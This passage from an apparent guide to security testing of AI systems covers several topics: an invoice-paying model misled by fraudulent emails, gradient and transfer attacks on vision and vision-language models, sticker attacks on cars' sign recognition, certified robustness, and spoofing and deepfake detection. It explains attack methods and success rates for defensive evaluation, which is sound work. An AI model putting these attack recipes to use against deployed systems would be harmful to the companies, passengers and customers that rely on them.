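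But these testers didn't know about the £500 threshold. A third round should use testers who do, and they will ask for £490 every time. If the model is just as easy to mislead about small invoices, all 40 payments go through without the clerk seeing them. The success rate returns to 20%, although the total loss is only £19,600. If the company adds a daily cap of £2,000 on automatic payments, a patient attacker can still collect all 40, but only four a day, so it takes ten days, during which somebody may notice.

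The round without controls is still worth running. If the clerk had caught every fraudulent draft, a test of the whole system would have recorded no successes, and the company would not have learned that one email in five worked on the model. It needs to know that before it raises the threshold or gives the clerk less time per payment. Testers should also try each control alone to find out which one is stopping the attacks.

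Testing the model and the clerk separately and multiplying their failure rates doesn't work when an attacker looks for inputs that mislead both, as with the bus's two recognisers. It would be cheaper than testing them together, and would give 2% for a model that fails 20% of the time and a clerk who misses one fraudulent draft in ten. The clerk may also do better in a trial than in normal work, because seeing a fraud every few minutes keeps the clerk alert, whereas normal work might bring one a month. Testers can get a fairer figure by mixing a few fake invoices into several weeks of ordinary work, with management's consent and a block that stops real money from leaving.

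### How strong an attacker to assume

The third round of that trial followed a rule from cryptography. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Applied to AI, *Kerckhoffs's principle* means testing against an attacker who knows the model and its defences. Biggio and colleagues similarly contrast security by design with "security by obscurity", which relies on keeping details of a system secret. Those details are hard to keep secret because employees change jobs, documents leak, and many companies build on models that anyone can download.

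This caution is justified because *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that a machine-learning conference had accepted that year and circumvented seven.

The comparison with ciphers is imperfect, however. Users can replace a stolen key in seconds, but a stolen model has no equivalent part to replace. Cryptographers can also prove that some methods are secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used machine-learning methods have no comparable proofs. An attacker with enough resources will therefore probably beat most AI systems in some way. A test that nearly every system fails doesn't help an organisation decide which to approve.

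Gilmer and colleagues object that the attackers in many academic threat models don't exist. They found that well over fifty papers on defending models against adversarial examples used much the same rules, giving the attacker a random input and allowing only slight changes to it. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes but found no compelling example. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

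Apruzzese and colleagues looked for evidence of what attackers actually do. They found no case in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations. Many white-box attacks calculate a gradient to find how small changes to an input would shift the model's output. The researchers then obtained data from a security company on about 9,000 web pages that its phishing detector could not classify with confidence in July 2022. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. When the researchers examined a small number of the rest, they found tricks known for decades.

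This evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests, and the paper concedes that the claim cannot yet be proved. The company selected pages on which the detector was unsure, so a page that an attacker had calculated to make the detector confidently wrong would not have been in the sample.

The answer may also depend on the kind of system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks are impractical against network intrusion detectors because outsiders cannot see the model's internals or query it freely. But *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who, instead of using gradients, makes random changes, keeps the best and repeats. This method requires feedback from the detector. Attackers may get plenty from a malware detector they can run on their own computer, but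 hardly any from a detector inside someone else's network.

Much of this dispute comes from treating an attacker's strength as a single quantity. Knowledge and freedom to act are separate, so a defence can withstand well-informed attackers who may make only tiny changes and still fail against an uninformed attacker who can make larger ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested a defence for recognising handwritten digits that had survived many attempts by other researchers, all limited to small changes in each pixel. When they changed the background freely but left the digit legible, the defence failed every time. They also drew lines at random angles across the digits, which required no knowledge of the model and produced an error after a median of six queries.

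Tests with well-informed attackers support different conclusions from tests where attackers have only an outsider's access. If well-informed testers fail, that is evidence that weaker attackers would fail too, but only those limited to the same kinds of alteration. If they succeed, they have shown that a weakness exists, but not that anyone is likely to find it. If testers with only an outsider's access succeed, the company has a direct reason to restrict the system, since a real outsider could do the same. If they fail, that is only weak evidence about anyone better equipped.

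If testers simulate both well-informed and uninformed attackers, they can check one result against the other. The well-informed attackers should do at least as well, because they can always ignore what they know. Gilmer and colleagues call the opposite result "hardness inversion" and treat it as a sign that the test was incomplete, perhaps because the attack software got stuck on a poor solution.

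It makes sense to start with cheap, realistic attacks and fix the flaws they reveal before paying specialists to try harder ones. The policy summariser may need only the cheap tests, since the company can trace an employee who tampers with a policy and correct a false summary. The payment system needs both kinds of test, because strangers can reach it, the company may never recover stolen money, and attackers have reason to repeat a method that works.

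A defence against strong attackers can also make a system worse at its ordinary work. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper with Gilmer but disagreed with part of it, suggested choosing between the two by approximating the conditions in which people will use the system, including how often an attacker is present. If attackers supply a share *a* of the inputs, then

overall error rate = (1 − a) · e₀ + a · e₁

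where e₀ is the error rate on ordinary inputs and e₁ the error rate under attack. Suppose a defence adds 2 percentage points to e₀ and takes 40 off e₁. It lowers the overall error rate only if *a* is above 2/(2 + 40), or about 5%. In a real comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, one defended model was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. The formula treats all errors as equally costly, though. If one stolen payment costs as much as 20 wrongly delayed invoices, the break-even share in the first example falls to 2/(2 + 20 × 40), or about 0.25%.

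### Recording and correcting a wrong assumption

Some of these assumptions will turn out to be wrong. For each one, the company should record the reason for it, who made it and when, which tests depend on it, and what evidence would disprove it. Suppose the company has recorded the assumption that outsiders don't know about the payment system's £500 threshold. Six months later, a clerk notices eleven invoices for between £480 and £499, all from suppliers that the company rarely uses. The invoices may be legitimate, but they are enough reason to doubt the assumption.

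The company should keep the old entry and add the date of the discovery and its best estimate of when outsiders could first have learned the threshold. Somebody then has to check the payments made between those dates. In the meantime, the clerk can approve every payment regardless of size. The testers look up which results relied on the assumption. The 6.5% success rate did, so it no longer supports the approval, but the 20% rate for the model without controls is unaffected. They should also find out why anyone believed that the threshold was secret. If nobody had checked, other entries with the same author or reasoning also need checking.

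An assumption can also be too pessimistic. Biggio and colleagues tested a system that identified people by face and fingerprint together. At a typical setting, it accepted 0.1% of impostors. The rate rose to 10% when they assumed that an impostor could copy the victim's face perfectly, and to about 70% when they assumed a perfect copy of the fingerprint. They acknowledged that a real attacker may not be able to make perfect copies. Trials with physical fakes could justify a lower figure at the next revalidation, but a lack of reported attacks could not, because the company may never find out about an impostor whom the system accepts.

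Correcting a threat assumption takes less work if testers try a range of values from the start. In another example, Biggio and colleagues compared two settings for a network intrusion detector whose training data an attacker could poison. One setting performed slightly better with no attack but became the worse choice once about 1% of the training data was malicious. The other setting's performance hardly changed until the share passed 30%. If a team had tested only at 0.5% and later learned that attackers could reach 5%, it would have to run the trials again. With results for the whole range, it could look up how both settings perform at 5% and switch the same day.

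## Adversarial examples: inputs altered to cause a wrong answer

In tests with adversarial examples, testers most often vary their assumption about how far the attacker may change an input, a limit written as ε (epsilon). At zero the attacker can do nothing, and at a high enough value the attacker can replace the input altogether. Any claim that a model resists attack must include ε, like the number of changed words in the spam example.

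### The worst change within a limit

Let x be an input, such as a photo of a stop sign, y the correct answer and f the model. The *loss* L measures how wrong the model's output is, and developers train a model by reducing it. The attacker does the reverse and looks for the change δ that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

If the model gets x + δ wrong, the attacker has an adversarial example. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer minimises the loss for that answer instead.

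The bars around δ stand for its size, which researchers measure in several ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a limit on it allows a big change in one place if the rest are small. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which is why papers give limits such as 8/255. At that ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can change every colour value by up to eight steps, or about 3% of the range.

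Such small changes can matter because their effects can add up. Suppose the bus company's sign reader multiplied each of 1,000 brightness values, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and reported a stop sign if the sum was positive. With ε = 0.03, an attacker can lower every value that has a positive weight by 0.03 and raise every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the sum by 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003, so all 1,000 lower it by 0.3. A photo that scored 0.2 now scores −0.1, and the sign reader misses the stop sign even though no single change is noticeable.

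If the signs of those changes were random, most would cancel out. The total would typically move by about √1,000 × 0.01 × 0.03, or 0.009, roughly thirty times less. A camera can therefore work well on grainy pictures and still fail under attack, so testing it with random noise reveals little about how it would perform against attackers.

### Following the gradient

In that model, the weights show the attacker which way to move each value. In a neural network the gradient does this job, because it gives the rate at which the loss would rise as each input value increased. The one-step method, known as the fast gradient sign method, calculates the gradient once, keeps only its signs and moves every value by the full limit:

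x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

For the linear sign reader, this finds the worst possible change. In a neural network the gradient varies from point to point, so a direction that looks best at the start may stop being useful halfway. *Projected gradient descent* deals with this by taking many small steps:

1. Start at the original input or at a random point within the limit.
2. Calculate the gradient there.
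3. Move each value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has gone further than ε from the original or outside the valid range. This is the projection.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used a closely related method, mostly with α at 0.15 times ε, and took 20 steps in some of its white-box tests. Those steps add up to 3ε, more than enough to cross the permitted range, which is 2ε wide. A tester who takes too few steps, or starts from only one point, may miss errors that an attacker using more steps or starting points would find. The test record should therefore include α, the number of steps and the number of starting points as well as ε.

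### Attacks from outside the model

An attacker who sees only a model's scores can estimate the gradient by changing one value at a time and watching the score. That takes about 1,000 queries per step for the linear sign reader, but about 150,000 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Practical attacks use fewer queries by changing many values at once and keeping the changes that help. If the model returns only a label, the attacker can start from a picture that already gets the wrong label, such as a speed limit sign, and gradually make it resemble the stop sign while checking that the label stays wrong. Hiding scores and limiting queries slow these attacks but don't remove the weakness.

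An attacker can prepare a transfer attack on a public model, called a surrogate, without querying the model under attack. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tested this on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They altered each source image until five public models represented it similarly to an unrelated target image. Each pixel's colour values could change by at most 16 on a 0–255 scale (an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255). They also varied brightness and colour balance while computing the changes, to make the changes depend less on features specific to the surrogates.

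In August 2026 they tried 1,000 pairs of images on each of five recent commercial models. The attack succeeded in 61.4% of attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. An attempt counted as a success if another language model rated the caption of the altered image at least half similar to the caption of the target. This criterion is loose for some uses. The company that reads invoices, for example, would need to count wrong amounts and account numbers, which these trials did not measure.

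The same paper shows that rerunning an old attack on a new model can be misleading. M-Attack, published in 2025, had a claimed success rate of over 90% against GPT-4o and other models of the time. When Jia and colleagues ran it on GPT-5.5, it succeeded in 28.5% of attempts, while their own attack succeeded in 69.6%. The two M-Attack figures come from different set-ups, so they do not measure the improvement between models exactly. But a company that had upgraded to GPT-5.5 and repeated only M-Attack would have badly underestimated the remaining risk.

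Attackers may not need to prepare each image separately. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) claims to be the first study of targeted attacks on closed vision-language models in which one change works across many images. If such a change is reliable, the attacker has to compute it only once, and a budget that assumes days of work for each altered image sets too low a barrier.

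### When a limit in pixels is the wrong limit

An altered image can have a different correct answer from the original, even when the changes stay within a pixel limit meant to prevent this. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites research in which accuracy under attack levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images also fooled people. On an invoice, a few faint strokes can turn a 1 into a 7, and a model that then reads 7 is correct. Testers can check for this by asking people who haven't seen the originals to label a sample of the altered inputs.

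The limit also excludes some changes that don't affect the correct answer. Suppose someone puts a sticker over 100 of the linear sign reader's 1,000 values and changes each by 0.5 in the harmful direction. The score falls by 0.5, more than the 0.3 that an attacker could achieve by changing every value by the ℓ∞ limit of 0.03. Each change is nearly 17 times that limit, so a test at that limit would never include the sticker, yet any driver would still recognize the stop sign. For the bus company, a more useful limit might be the area of a sign that a vandal could cover without a maintenance crew noticing.

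Pixel limits make no sense at all for tables of records. Suppose the company that pays invoices adds a model that scores each invoice for fraud risk from its amount, number of items, due date and supplier history. A gradient attack might propose 3.6 items and a tax figure that doesn't match the amount. The accounting software would reject that record before the model saw it. The definition needs a different constraint:

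maximise L(f(x′), y) subject to x′ ∈ A(x)

A(x) is the set of records that the attacker could submit in place of x. Testers describe this set by listing which fields the attacker controls, which values are valid and which fields must change together. They search only within the set and pass every result through the ordinary software checks.

In these tests, the money, time or effort a change takes matters more than its numerical size. A fraudster can easily change a due date but may need six months to build up a six-month payment history. Splitting one £900 invoice into three of £300 changes the data a lot but takes almost no money or effort. The tester also has to confirm that the altered record is still useful to the attacker, since an invoice for £1 may pass the fraud model but isn't worth sending.

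### Patches that survive distance and light

An attack on a real sign has to work after printing and when the sign is viewed from a moving vehicle in changing light. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) divides the process into calculating the change, making the physical object, photographing it and carrying out the attack. It notes that physical changes usually have to be much larger than digital ones because a camera loses fine detail.

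To find a change that lasts, the attacker maximises the average loss over many simulated views:

maximise the average over t of L(f(t(x + δ)), y)

Each t is a random transformation that might shrink, tilt or darken the image. A pattern that works only from straight ahead scores badly on this average, so the search favours patterns that work from many positions. Testers can use the same calculation to prepare patches, but they must still print and photograph them because no simulation covers every effect of ink, lens and weather.

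Some physical attacks leave the sign untouched. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists attacks on sign recognition that use shadows, lasers or the way a camera's shutter scans a scene. A company that inspects its signs only for stickers would miss these attacks.

### Sign attacks on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported a successful attack on a commercial car's sign recognition. But success on one car doesn't establish how often laboratory attacks also work on commercial products. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) set out to measure this in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which they presented at NDSS 2025, a computer security conference.

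The researchers borrowed or rented four recent car models from four of the best-selling brands in the US. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph speed limit signs, which gave five pairs of car and sign. The researchers rebuilt three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from the camera, and prepared each attack on two public AI models. They tested each of the 30 resulting combinations in three drives at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park, on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

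Every car displayed every unaltered sign. Of the 30 combinations, 28 never succeeded and two succeeded all three times, so 6.67% of attempts succeeded. In the original papers, the same attacks had succeeded 51.6% of the time on average against models that the attackers had not used to prepare them. The attacks also ranked differently on the cars than in the laboratory. The attack with the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on every car. The attack with the lowest, 18.9%, worked reliably on one car's stop sign detection when the researchers prepared it on one public model, but never when they used the other.

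Wang and colleagues suggest that part of the explanation lies outside the recognition model. Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had driven past its position, even if the sign disappeared for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. If the approach has five stretches and a patch has an independent 50% chance of working in each, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. An attacker trying to make the car detect a sign that isn't there needs to succeed in only one stretch, and the chance of succeeding in at least one is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

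Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks and the only car that failed had it. The researchers also ran each combination only three times, and an attack that works half the time will fail all three times in one case out of eight. The low speed may have made hiding a sign harder than it would be in traffic, because a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but less than four at 30 mph, which gives the slower car far more time to detect the sign. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of cars with sign recognition sold in the US in 2023, but that figure is probably too high because it counts all sales by five brands and they tested only four models.

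A later study, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), tested the kind of attack that memory should make easier. The researchers used an image generator to design patterns that look like adverts or graffiti to people but that a car reads as a traffic sign. This is close to spoofing, except that the pattern doesn't have to look like a sign to a person. The attack succeeded 97% of the time on two commercial systems. The two studies share some researchers but used different attacks, so memory alone may not account for the gap in their results. For the bus company, the 6.67% figure doesn't justify skipping its own trials. Those trials should include false stop signs as well as hidden ones, because a bus that brakes unnecessarily can injure standing passengers.

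### What adversarial training achieves

In *adversarial training*, developers attack the model while they train it. For each batch of training images, they search for the changes within ε that raise the model's loss most, usually by projected gradient descent. They then adjust the model's settings to lower the loss on the altered images, so that it learns to answer correctly despite the changes.

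Training on adversarial examples can make a model much harder to attack, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will resist every attack, because the search for examples during training may miss the worst change. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained on one-step attacks, with changes limited to 8/255, got 84.89% of ordinary images right. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of four stronger attacks, it got 0.00% right at the same limit. The network had learned to resist little beyond the one-step method. Many published defences have failed similarly against attacks designed specifically for them.

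*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, the most robust model classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under attack at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. On ImageNet, which has larger photos in 1,000 classes, the 30 models averaged 73.12% without an attack and 46.69% under attack at half that limit. The models date from 2018 to 2024, so newer ones may do better.

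Bunzel also calculated that the robust models had lower ordinary accuracy than ordinary models of the same or a similar design, by an average of 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.52 on ImageNet. For the bus company, these losses belong in the break-even calculation that compares ordinary errors with errors under attack.

Larger limits are also harder to defend against. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack results for small, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks of one design. Accuracy under attack was 46.95% at 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255 and 22.29% at 16/255, the limit used in the attacks on vision-language models.

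### What a certificate guarantees

*Certified robustness* replaces the search for attacks with a proof that no change within a given size can alter the model's answer to a particular input. The proof is easy for the linear sign reader. At ε = 0.03, no attacker can move its score by more than 0.3, so a photo that scores 0.5 is safe from every such change, including those nobody has thought of. That photo's guarantee holds up to ε = 0.05, where the score could reach zero.

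Neural networks need more work. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) sorts the methods into three families. Relaxation methods calculate a range that must contain every output the network could produce within the limit. Lipschitz networks have a built-in cap on how fast their outputs can change, so the lead of the top answer over its nearest rival gives a safe distance, much as in the linear case. *Randomised smoothing* adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the most common answer. If σ is the strength of the noise, and p_A and p_B are the shares of copies that get the top two answers, *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) gives the guaranteed ℓ2 radius as

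R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is about 0.32. That may sound large next to 8/255, which is about 0.03, but the two numbers measure different things. If an attacker changes all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image by the same amount, the ℓ2 size is about 388 times that amount. An ℓ2 radius of 0.32 therefore covers a uniform change of only about a fifth of one brightness step, whereas the attacks on vision-language models could use sixteen steps.

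Smoothing certificates also have a small chance of being wrong, because testers can only estimate p_A and p_B from samples. *LipNeXt* (2026) says this chance is typically below 0.1% and that certifying each image takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the model. It argues that even this error rate is too high for security-critical uses and instead scales Lipschitz networks, which have no such sampling error, to billions of parameters.

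Guarantees against larger changes also cover fewer inputs. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model gets right and can certify at a given radius, which is the maximum size of change covered. For one smoothing method on CIFAR-10, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracy of 69.8% at a radius of 0.5 and 29.2% at 3.0, with size measured as the sum of all the changes. A certificate doesn't establish that the answer is correct, and a certificate for faint changes doesn't cover a visible change such as a sticker.

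For revalidation, a certificate has a clear advantage over a test result because a newly published attack can't make the certificate out of date. If the proof is sound and the attack stays within the radius, the attack will fail. With adversarial training, testers have to try each relevant new attack.

### What to rerun after a change

For each new model version, testers should recalculate gradient and query attacks on it and prepare transfer attacks on several current public models. They should also recalculate robustness certificates, because these proofs depend on the model's exact weights. They can reuse descriptions of what an attacker could do to a sign or a record.

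Testers should run new physical trials when the camera changes, even if the model is the same. A sharper lens may pick up printed detail that the old one blurred, and a different sensor may render the ink differently. Results from tests that fed altered image files straight into the model still apply to the model, but testers should repeat a sample of those tests with photos from the new camera, since the model may have lower confidence in its answers on those photos.

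Preprocessing is any change made to an image between the camera and the model, such as resizing, compression or filtering. In trials by Jia and colleagues on six commercial models, with 100 image pairs per model, JPEG compression cut the attacks' average success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%, and a filter that smooths each pixel using its neighbours cut it to 60.5%. Testers should include any new step in the attack calculation, as an attacker who knew about it would. They also have to check that certificates still apply to the image as it leaves the camera. If a new step doubles the contrast, it also doubles the attacker's change, so the guaranteed radius at the camera is half the radius at the model.

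A new operating environment mainly affects the physical trials. If the bus company adds night services or faster roads, it needs to repeat the trials on a closed track, under headlights or at the higher speeds. New kinds of sign need their own trials. When Ma and colleagues left out the steps that adapt their attack to unfamiliar signs, it succeeded 82.2% of the time with stop signs but 14.6% with Chinese speed limit signs. With those steps, the attack worked well on several types of sign, so a low rate on a new type may only mean that nobody has adapted the attack to it yet.

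## Spoofing: forged identities, media and sensor signals

If someone bolts a well-made replica stop sign to a lamp post, the vision model on a bus will recognise it and the bus will brake. The model is right that the image shows a stop sign, but the highway authority didn't put it there. A better model can help against adversarial examples, but here it would only recognise the replica more reliably.

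### Where spoofing ends

To tell a spoof from an adversarial example, testers can ask whether a careful person with only the same sensor data would reach the same answer as the system. A silicone mask of a bank customer, a clone of a caller's voice and a plywood tank seen from the air are all spoofs, because they would look or sound real to a person too. A patterned sticker on a stop sign is an adversarial example, because any driver would still see a stop sign.

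Spoofing can overlap with attacks on the model itself. A crude mask that a phone accepts as a face, though no person would, both forges an identity and exploits a weakness in the model. Many systems also have a second model that judges whether the input is genuine, and a successful spoof makes that model misclassify the input. Attackers can combine both kinds of attack by adding a calculated distortion to a cloned voice to get it past this check. Testers should therefore record which part failed, since retraining a face recogniser does not fix a weak check on whether the face is real.

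### Fakes shown to the sensor

In a *presentation attack*, someone shows a fake to the sensor, such as a photo held up to a camera or a recording played into a microphone. ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the international standard numbered 30107-3, defines two error rates for the software that tries to detect such fakes:

APCER = attacks of one type accepted as genuine ÷ all attacks of that type

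BPCER = genuine users rejected as attacks ÷ all attempts by genuine users

APCER stands for attack presentation classification error rate, and BPCER stands for bona fide presentation classification error rate. The standard calls each type of fake a species. A species covers fakes made by one production method, such as masks of different people made in the same way from the same material.

Suppose the bank from the earlier example also lets customers log in by showing their face to its app. Its testers try three types of fake:

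| Type of fake | Trials | Accepted as genuine | APCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photo | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Video replayed on a screen | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| Mask | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| All types together | 600 | 33 | (average 5.5%) |

The 5.5% average applies to an attacker who picks an attack type at random. An attacker who knows about masks will use one every time. If attempts are independent, that attacker has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, compared with 25% when calculated from the average. The average also depends on how the testers divide their trials among attack types. Another 400 photo trials with two successes would lower it to 3.5% without making the app any safer.

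ISO/IEC's example compares two systems on ten types of fake. One detects every attack of the first nine types and none of the tenth, so it detects 90% overall. The other detects 85% of every type. The system with the better average is less secure, because anyone who discovers the tenth type can get in every time, unless something else blocks that type. The standard therefore includes a version of APCER that uses the error rate for the most successful type within a given "attack potential", meaning the attacker's knowledge, skill, resources and motivation. If the bank has good grounds for ruling out masks, its worst relevant figure is the 1% for replayed video.

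The bank has to report BPCER at the same setting, because a check that rejects everybody has an APCER of 0%. Both rates measure only how well the check distinguishes fakes from real faces. A mask might pass as a living face and still fail to match the customer's stored photo, so the standard defines a separate rate for how often the complete system accepts impostors.

These figures don't generalize well to other materials or laboratories. Fingerprint fakes vary in material, thickness, moisture and age, and ISO/IEC estimates that testers could easily define tens of thousands of types from current materials. Even testing all of them would reveal little about how well a new material would work. Another laboratory may also get a different rate for the same type, because attackers improve with practice. The bank should therefore treat the 15% as proof that masks work, not as the highest rate a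 skilled attacker could achieve.

### Forged data that bypasses the sensor

In *media injection*, the attacker feeds forged data directly into the system instead of showing it to the camera. ID Tech's *New standard introduced for assessing biometric injection attacks* lists virtual cameras (software that poses as a camera) and smartphone emulators as common routes. According to Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, Kévin Carta of the testing company CLR Labs explained that good detectors easily recognise a screen held up to the camera, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera.

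ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only attacks at the capture device. An app could have an APCER of 0% for every type of fake and still accept an injected video, so the bank needs a separate test.

An app can defend against injected forgeries by checking that the data came from a real camera and that the media are genuine. To test the camera check separately, testers can first submit an untouched recording of a consenting volunteer through a virtual camera. If the app accepts it, an attacker may need only a convincing deepfake (AI-generated media that imitates a real person). Testers can then inject forgeries of increasing quality to see how much protection the media check adds. If they used only forgeries and the app rejected them all, they wouldn't know whether the app blocked injected media or the forgeries were poor.

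Europe has a provisional specification for such tests. CEN, the European standards body, approved *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), or CEN/TS 18099, in October 2024 for an initial three years. After two years, CEN asks its members whether to turn it into a full European Standard. The Slovak edition, ÚNMS SR's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), is open for comments until November 2026. Sweden approved its edition, SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), in February 2026. Its scope includes guidance on test plans but excludes presentation attacks, which the ISO/IEC standard covers. A worldwide counterpart, ISO 25456, was still in development that month, according to iProov (2026), which sells identity checks.

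In the US, NIST finished the fourth revision of its identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4, in July 2025. The authentication volume, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), applies to people who use government systems over a network. NIST says the revision's changes include controls for injection attacks and forged media, and recommended metrics for continuous evaluation. The metrics give an agency a reason to keep measuring after approval.

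### Detectors and forgeries newer than their training data

Most deepfake detectors learn from collections of known fakes. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests how well detectors cope with later ones. The researchers gathered 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes during 2024. The material came from 88 websites and included 52 languages. They ran nine freely available detectors on this material and compared the results with those on the detectors' original test data.

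AUC measures a detector's performance as the chance that it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. On average, AUC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. One voice detector, AASIST, fell from 1.00 to 0.43, slightly worse than guessing.

The age of the fakes explains only part of this. The collection was unusually hard because people tended to submit items they couldn't judge themselves. It also contained music, silences and languages that the detectors may never have been trained on. The clearest evidence about new generators comes from videos apparently made by diffusion models, a newer kind of image and video generator. Two detectors were 21.3% less accurate on these than on other videos, but the gap shrank to 5.4% after the researchers retrained the detectors on part of the collection.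 Retraining also raised AASIST's AUC to 0.91.

Poor tuning may account for some of the other failures. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) raised one method's accuracy on the images from 63% in the original study to 81%, mainly by choosing better training settings (*Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*). The best commercial image detector had scored 82%.

A later test found a similar drop for video. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) took 271 real clips of people speaking in public and used seven recent generators to produce 2,420 matching fakes. They then tested nine detectors trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. The detectors' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 on another collection of face manipulations, but from 0.44 to 0.70 on the new fakes. The new fakes were entirely synthetic scenes, though, and the detectors had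 been trained to find altered faces in real footage, so the result shows the effect of a change in the kind of forgery as well as its date.

#### Cloned voices

ASVspoof is a series of contests in detecting fake speech. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes an edition designed to test detectors on unfamiliar attacks. Contestants received eight kinds of attack for training and eight for development, and the organisers tested their detectors on 16 others with different speakers. The people who built the later attacks had tuned them against stand-in detectors, and some added filters intended to defeat detection.

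The contest reported the *equal error rate*, which is the error rate when a detector is set so that the share of fakes it accepts equals the share of genuine speech it rejects. Two detectors that had done well in earlier contests had rates of 29% and 36%. The best entry that used only the organisers' training data reached 8.61%, and the best with access to outside data and pre-trained speech models reached 2.59%. Several of the 16 final attacks were modified versions of ones in the development set, so the winners may do less well against entirely new attacks. The organisers' fuller evaluation, also called *ASVspoof 5* and published in April 2026, found that performance fell under adversarial attacks and compression by neural networks.

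*VoxENES 2026* (Sharma and Wang, 2026) tested eight existing detectors, without retraining, on English and Spanish speech from ten more recent generators. The best detector had an equal error rate of 28.98%, and four had rates of 47% or more, where 50% is guessing. The best detector was trained on ASVspoof 5 data, but so was one with a rate of 51.5%, which suggests that recent training data alone isn't enough.

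Ordinary processing also changed the results. MP3 compression raised the best detector's equal error rate from 26.7% to 48.4%, while added white noise lowered it to 17.4%. The noise result may be misleading because the dataset lists processed copies only of the synthetic clips, so a detector could have scored well by detecting the noise. Testers should put genuine and forged recordings through the same telephone line or compression before comparing them.

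#### A good ranking can hide a bad setting

AUC and the equal error rate both measure how well a detector separates fakes from genuine items, but a bank has to choose one threshold in advance. When the ASVspoof organisers also scored entries at a fixed threshold, the entry with the 2.59% equal error rate accepted every fake, because its scores all fell between 0 and 1, above the contest's cut-off for genuine speech. This was partly due to the contest rules, which didn't require contestants to put their scores on the scale that the threshold assumed. But a bank that installed the detector with the same mismatched threshold would still have had no protection against fakes.

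Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, report a less extreme case from their own company's product. On the Deepfake-Eval-2024 videos, the detector had an AUC of 0.822, better than the best commercial result in the original study. When they set it to flag only 1% of genuine videos (a BPCER of 1%, in the bank's terms), it caught 24% of the fakes.

The same company keeps retraining its detector on new fakes. Later versions raised the AUC on generators absent from the oldest version's training data, from 0.842 to 0.902 for images and from 0.864 to 0.936 for video. These results come from a vendor testing its own product and need independent confirmation, but the improvement is consistent with the retraining results in Deepfake-Eval-2024.

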